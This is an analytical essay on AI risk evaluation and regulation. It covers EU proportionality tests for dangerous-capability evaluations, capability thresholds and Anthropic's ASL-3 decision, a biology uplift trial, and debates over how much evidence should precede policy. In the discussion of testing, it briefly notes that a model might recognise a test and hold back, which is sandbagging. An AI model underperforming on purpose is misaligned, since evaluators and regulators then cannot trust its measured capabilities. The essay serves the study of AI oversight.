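Testing is one of the cheaper precautions, but it can still be excessive. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks those models might pose. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, ask how much evaluation a regulator can justifiably demand. Several of them work for the European Commission's AI Office, though they give their own views. They apply three requirements from EU law:

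- suitability: the evaluation provides useful information about the risk
- necessity: no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative
- balance: the burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information

A suitable evaluation should resemble real conditions, test for the particular danger, and use sound methods of measurement. It should also detect changes in a model's ability, which a test cannot do if every model scores close to zero or 100 per cent.

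Mougan and colleagues illustrate the requirements with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the part of the code where researchers have planted a flaw, which makes the task much easier than a real attack. Success is therefore only a weak sign of danger, but a model that fails is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and covers more stages of an attack, but it is harder to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the most reliable results, but appears to cost the most.

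All three tests can be necessary, because each provides a level of information that the others cannot provide more cheaply. A regulator could therefore start with the easiest test and move on only if the result is worrying or unclear. Suppose the easiest test costs $10,000 per model and the hardest costs $500,000. Giving the hardest to ten models would cost $5 million. If all ten take the easiest test first and seven clearly fail it, only three need the hardest, and the total falls to $1.6 million.

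A model's failure on a test justifies ending testing only if the model really lacks the ability being tested. It might do badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, or because it recognised the test and held back. Mougan and colleagues therefore say that a model has to fail "convincingly and unambiguously" before testing stops.

Under this approach, the amount of testing depends on current estimates of the probability and severity of harm, and on how confident the evaluators are in them. If no estimate exists yet, the regulator can start from the model's training data, how its developers built it, and how many people will use it. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. Nobody needs to have been harmed before testing begins. Disagreement about probability also matters less than it would for a ban, because testing for a danger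 that doesn't exist wastes some money and time, while a ban would deprive people of the technology.

The approach still leaves much to judgement. Information and burden have no common unit, and Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the final balance depends partly on values. They also say little about what should happen after a model does well on the hardest test, which the companies' own rules address.

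### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a measured level of what an AI system can do that triggers a safeguard agreed beforehand. Anthropic's rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as they stood in 2025, show the four steps.

| Step | What the company must decide | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Who could use the model to do what harm? | Somebody with basic technical training makes or obtains such a weapon and uses it |
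| Test | What evidence would show that the model could help? | Experts question the model, and volunteers attempt related tasks with and without it |
| Trigger | What result requires action? | The model could give such a person significant help, or the company cannot rule this out |
| Safeguard | What must the company then do? | Protect the model better against theft and block requests for help with these weapons |

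The company has to define the threat scenario first because the scenario determines which tests are relevant. A model's score on a chemistry exam is weak evidence of danger if would-be attackers usually fail for lack of practical skill. The company also needs to choose the trigger before it sees the results, because otherwise it can decide that whatever score the model achieved is acceptable.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that the safeguard needs a measurable standard too. A promise that a filter will stop 99 per cent of a specified set of attempts is much easier to check than a general promise to filter dangerous requests. They also recommend a margin of safety, because a dangerous ability may appear unexpectedly, and a commitment to pause development or release if the safeguards fall short.

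People with very different estimates of catastrophic risk could agree on such a rule, because they only have to agree on what result would be worrying and what to do about it. But the rule still contains an unstated judgement about probability. A company that releases a dangerous model behind a filter that is 99 per cent effective has accepted the risk from the remaining 1 per cent, even if it never calculated that risk. Stelling and her colleagues want companies to state the greatest risk they will accept, so that outsiders can see if the standard slips.

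### Anthropic's decision and a laboratory trial

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. In effect, Anthropic adopted the burden of proof that European law places on makers of medicines.

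One reason was a trial in which volunteers drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. According to the model's system card, experts gave an average score of 25 per cent to the plans of volunteers who had only the internet, and 63 per cent to the plans of those who also used Opus 4. The difference is large, but the volunteers only had to write a plan. Carrying it out would also require skill with living cells and delicate equipment, which a good plan does not provide.

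A later experiment tested that skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks related to producing a virus. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

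These percentages are about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the usual margin of error for the success rate with the models runs from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times it. The models therefore probably did not multiply novices' success many times over, but they might still have doubled it. A trial would need about 710 people to have a good chance of detecting an increase from 6 to 12 per cent.

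The results for individual tasks are also consistent with a modest effect. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

The trial is better evidence than the planning exercise of what novices could do in a laboratory in 2025. It is weak evidence about models released since then, and it did not test trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack. Anthropic's decision shows how the company acted when its own tests could not rule out that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon, but it does not show that the model could have done so.

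In May 2025, before the trial's result was available, the company had to choose whether to release the model with the safeguards or without them. If it had left them out and the model had proved dangerous, people might have died. Including them took engineering work, and the filters wrongly blocked some harmless questions. Because the possible deaths were so much worse than these drawbacks, the decision was reasonable even if the danger later proves to have been small.

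A threshold should also allow companies to relax a safeguard when new evidence suggests less danger. If a larger trial found that current models helped neither novices nor trained biologists, Anthropic would have good reason to lower its estimate of the danger. If the rule responded only to evidence of greater danger, companies would tend to keep adding safeguards, whatever the size of the risk.

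### When the promise is to stop

Pausing demands more of a company than adding filters does, so a promise to pause is a harder test of whether the company will keep to its rules. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0, which relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

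A serious argument for this change is that if a pause by one company would give less careful rivals the lead, it fails Steel's consistency test for the same reason as a ban in one country. But the response then no longer depends only on what the model can do. The same test result could lead to a pause when Anthropic is far ahead and to continued training when it is not, although the model would be equally dangerous in both cases.

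If every company makes its caution depend on what its rivals do, perhaps none will ever have to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already warned of this after examining the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025. Several measured risk relative to competitors, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

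Stelling and her colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. One of the researchers had also helped write the proposal that the criteria come from, and someone with a different idea of good practice might score the frameworks more generously. Even so, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have avoided much of the vagueness.

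The law can make such promises harder to break. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million for violating them. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company may be able to avoid one by rewriting the commitment. If a company can easily change a threshold when it is about to apply, the threshold does not set a standard in advance.

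### How much evidence to wait for

The biology trial appeared about nine months after Anthropic's decision, and by then companies had released newer models. Evidence about AI often arrives this late. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave them too little time to protect people.

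Whether to wait depends on how soon the danger could arrive and how much people would learn by waiting. Suppose a $2 billion measure would prevent a $100 billion disaster. The danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and a one-year study would show whether it is. Acting now costs $2 billion. Waiting reduces the average cost of the measure to $200 million, because people would pay for it only if the study confirmed the danger, but the disaster might strike during the year. On these figures, waiting is better if a real danger would have less than an 18 per cent chance of striking before the study ends. If the study would leave people as unsure as before, waiting only exposes them to another year of risk.

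In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are already happening and simple to measure, and companies can withhold much of the information about their models. Casper and his co-authors compare the demand for more proof to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

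The comparison applies best to a company that asks for evidence while withholding it. Many independent researchers are unconvinced for good reasons, so not everyone who wants more evidence is stalling. The comparison also gives no reason to believe a particular warning, because a false alarm would lack evidence too. Casper and his colleagues mainly conclude that governments should first require measures that produce evidence, such as registers of powerful models, access for outside researchers, and incident reports.

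*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of academics and policy experts, recommends that policy draw on experiments, simulations and the history of other technologies as well as on observed harm. It argues, for example, that people do not need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great damage.

The example refutes the claim that only past harm can justify a precaution. It helps less in judging how strong the evidence about AI is. Physicists could predict the damage because they had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions and had measured the energy they release. Nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system would escape control. Tests of whether a model can find flaws in software or help a novice are closer to such measurements, so the California group's argument supports precautions against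 misuse more strongly than precautions against extinction.

Different sides of this dispute agree more than their language suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. They recommend research on how criminals actually use AI, and joint projects between researchers who disagree. The sides still disagree about what governments should do before the new evidence arrives.

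### Measures that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose measures that would do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Their examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and more technical expertise in government. A whistleblower law would help expose fraud or an unsafe product even if no AI ever threatened humanity. Better controls on dangerous biological materials would hinder terrorists whether or not they used a chatbot.

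By contrast, they reject policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as requiring a licence to build it or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, these policies would reduce competition and make many products depend on the same few models. A flaw in one of those models could then affect every product that depends on it.

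Accepting only measures that have some other benefit is an attractive standard for a government that cannot settle the probability of catastrophe, but it excludes some sensible precautions. The council is right to buy the siren below the dam, even though the siren would be a waste of money if the dam were certain to hold. Under this standard, the council could buy it only if it also warned of something else.

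A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raised the opposite problem, asking whether policies should also help if the risk is high. The table applies both conditions to four measures.

| Measure | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports of serious incidents | Reveal ordinary faults | Give early warning, but do not stop a dangerous system |
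| Controls on dangerous biological materials | Hinder attackers who do not use AI | Help, but may not keep up with a large rise in the number of capable attackers |
| Wider release of open-weight models | Increases competition and independent research | May put a dangerous system beyond anyone's control |
| Licences for the most powerful models | Reduce competition and raise costs | May prevent a dangerous system from reaching the public |

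The first two measures help in both cases, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the controls on materials stop nine out of ten people who try to make a biological weapon. If ten people try, one gets through. If AI enables 1,000 people to try, the controls still stop nine out of ten, but 100 get through. The standard identifies measures worth having, but a government that adopted all of them could still be far too exposed.

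The last two measures each fail one of the conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still recommends doing so cautiously and preparing to change course if AI develops differently. That plan depends on governments being able to undo the policy. They can repeal a licensing law, although the companies that benefit from it may resist. They cannot recall an open model from everyone who has downloaded it. If the risk might be high, this is a reason to test the most capable models with particular care before anyone releases them openly.

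Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that restrictions do not work in the high-risk case either. The knowledge of how to build powerful models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and restrictions would let only researchers at a few companies study the models closely. In their essay on probabilities, they go further and say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. The same reader pointed out that this claim is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can estimate that risk. They could compare the two policies without estimating the total risk, but they would need evidence about what rival developers would do, which is as uncertain as much of what they reject in other people's forecasts.

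A conditional law could avoid part of this choice. A legislature could decide now that a developer needs a licence only if its model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving novices substantial help in a laboratory trial large enough to detect the effect. If no model crosses it, developers pay for little more than the tests. If one does, the licence requirement takes effect without another long argument about whether enough harm has occurred to justify it. Some harmless models would probably cross the threshold, and the test might miss a dangerous one, so the law would need regular review. Someone other than the companies should decide any change to the threshold and give public reasons for it, because a company close to the limit has a commercial motive to raise it.
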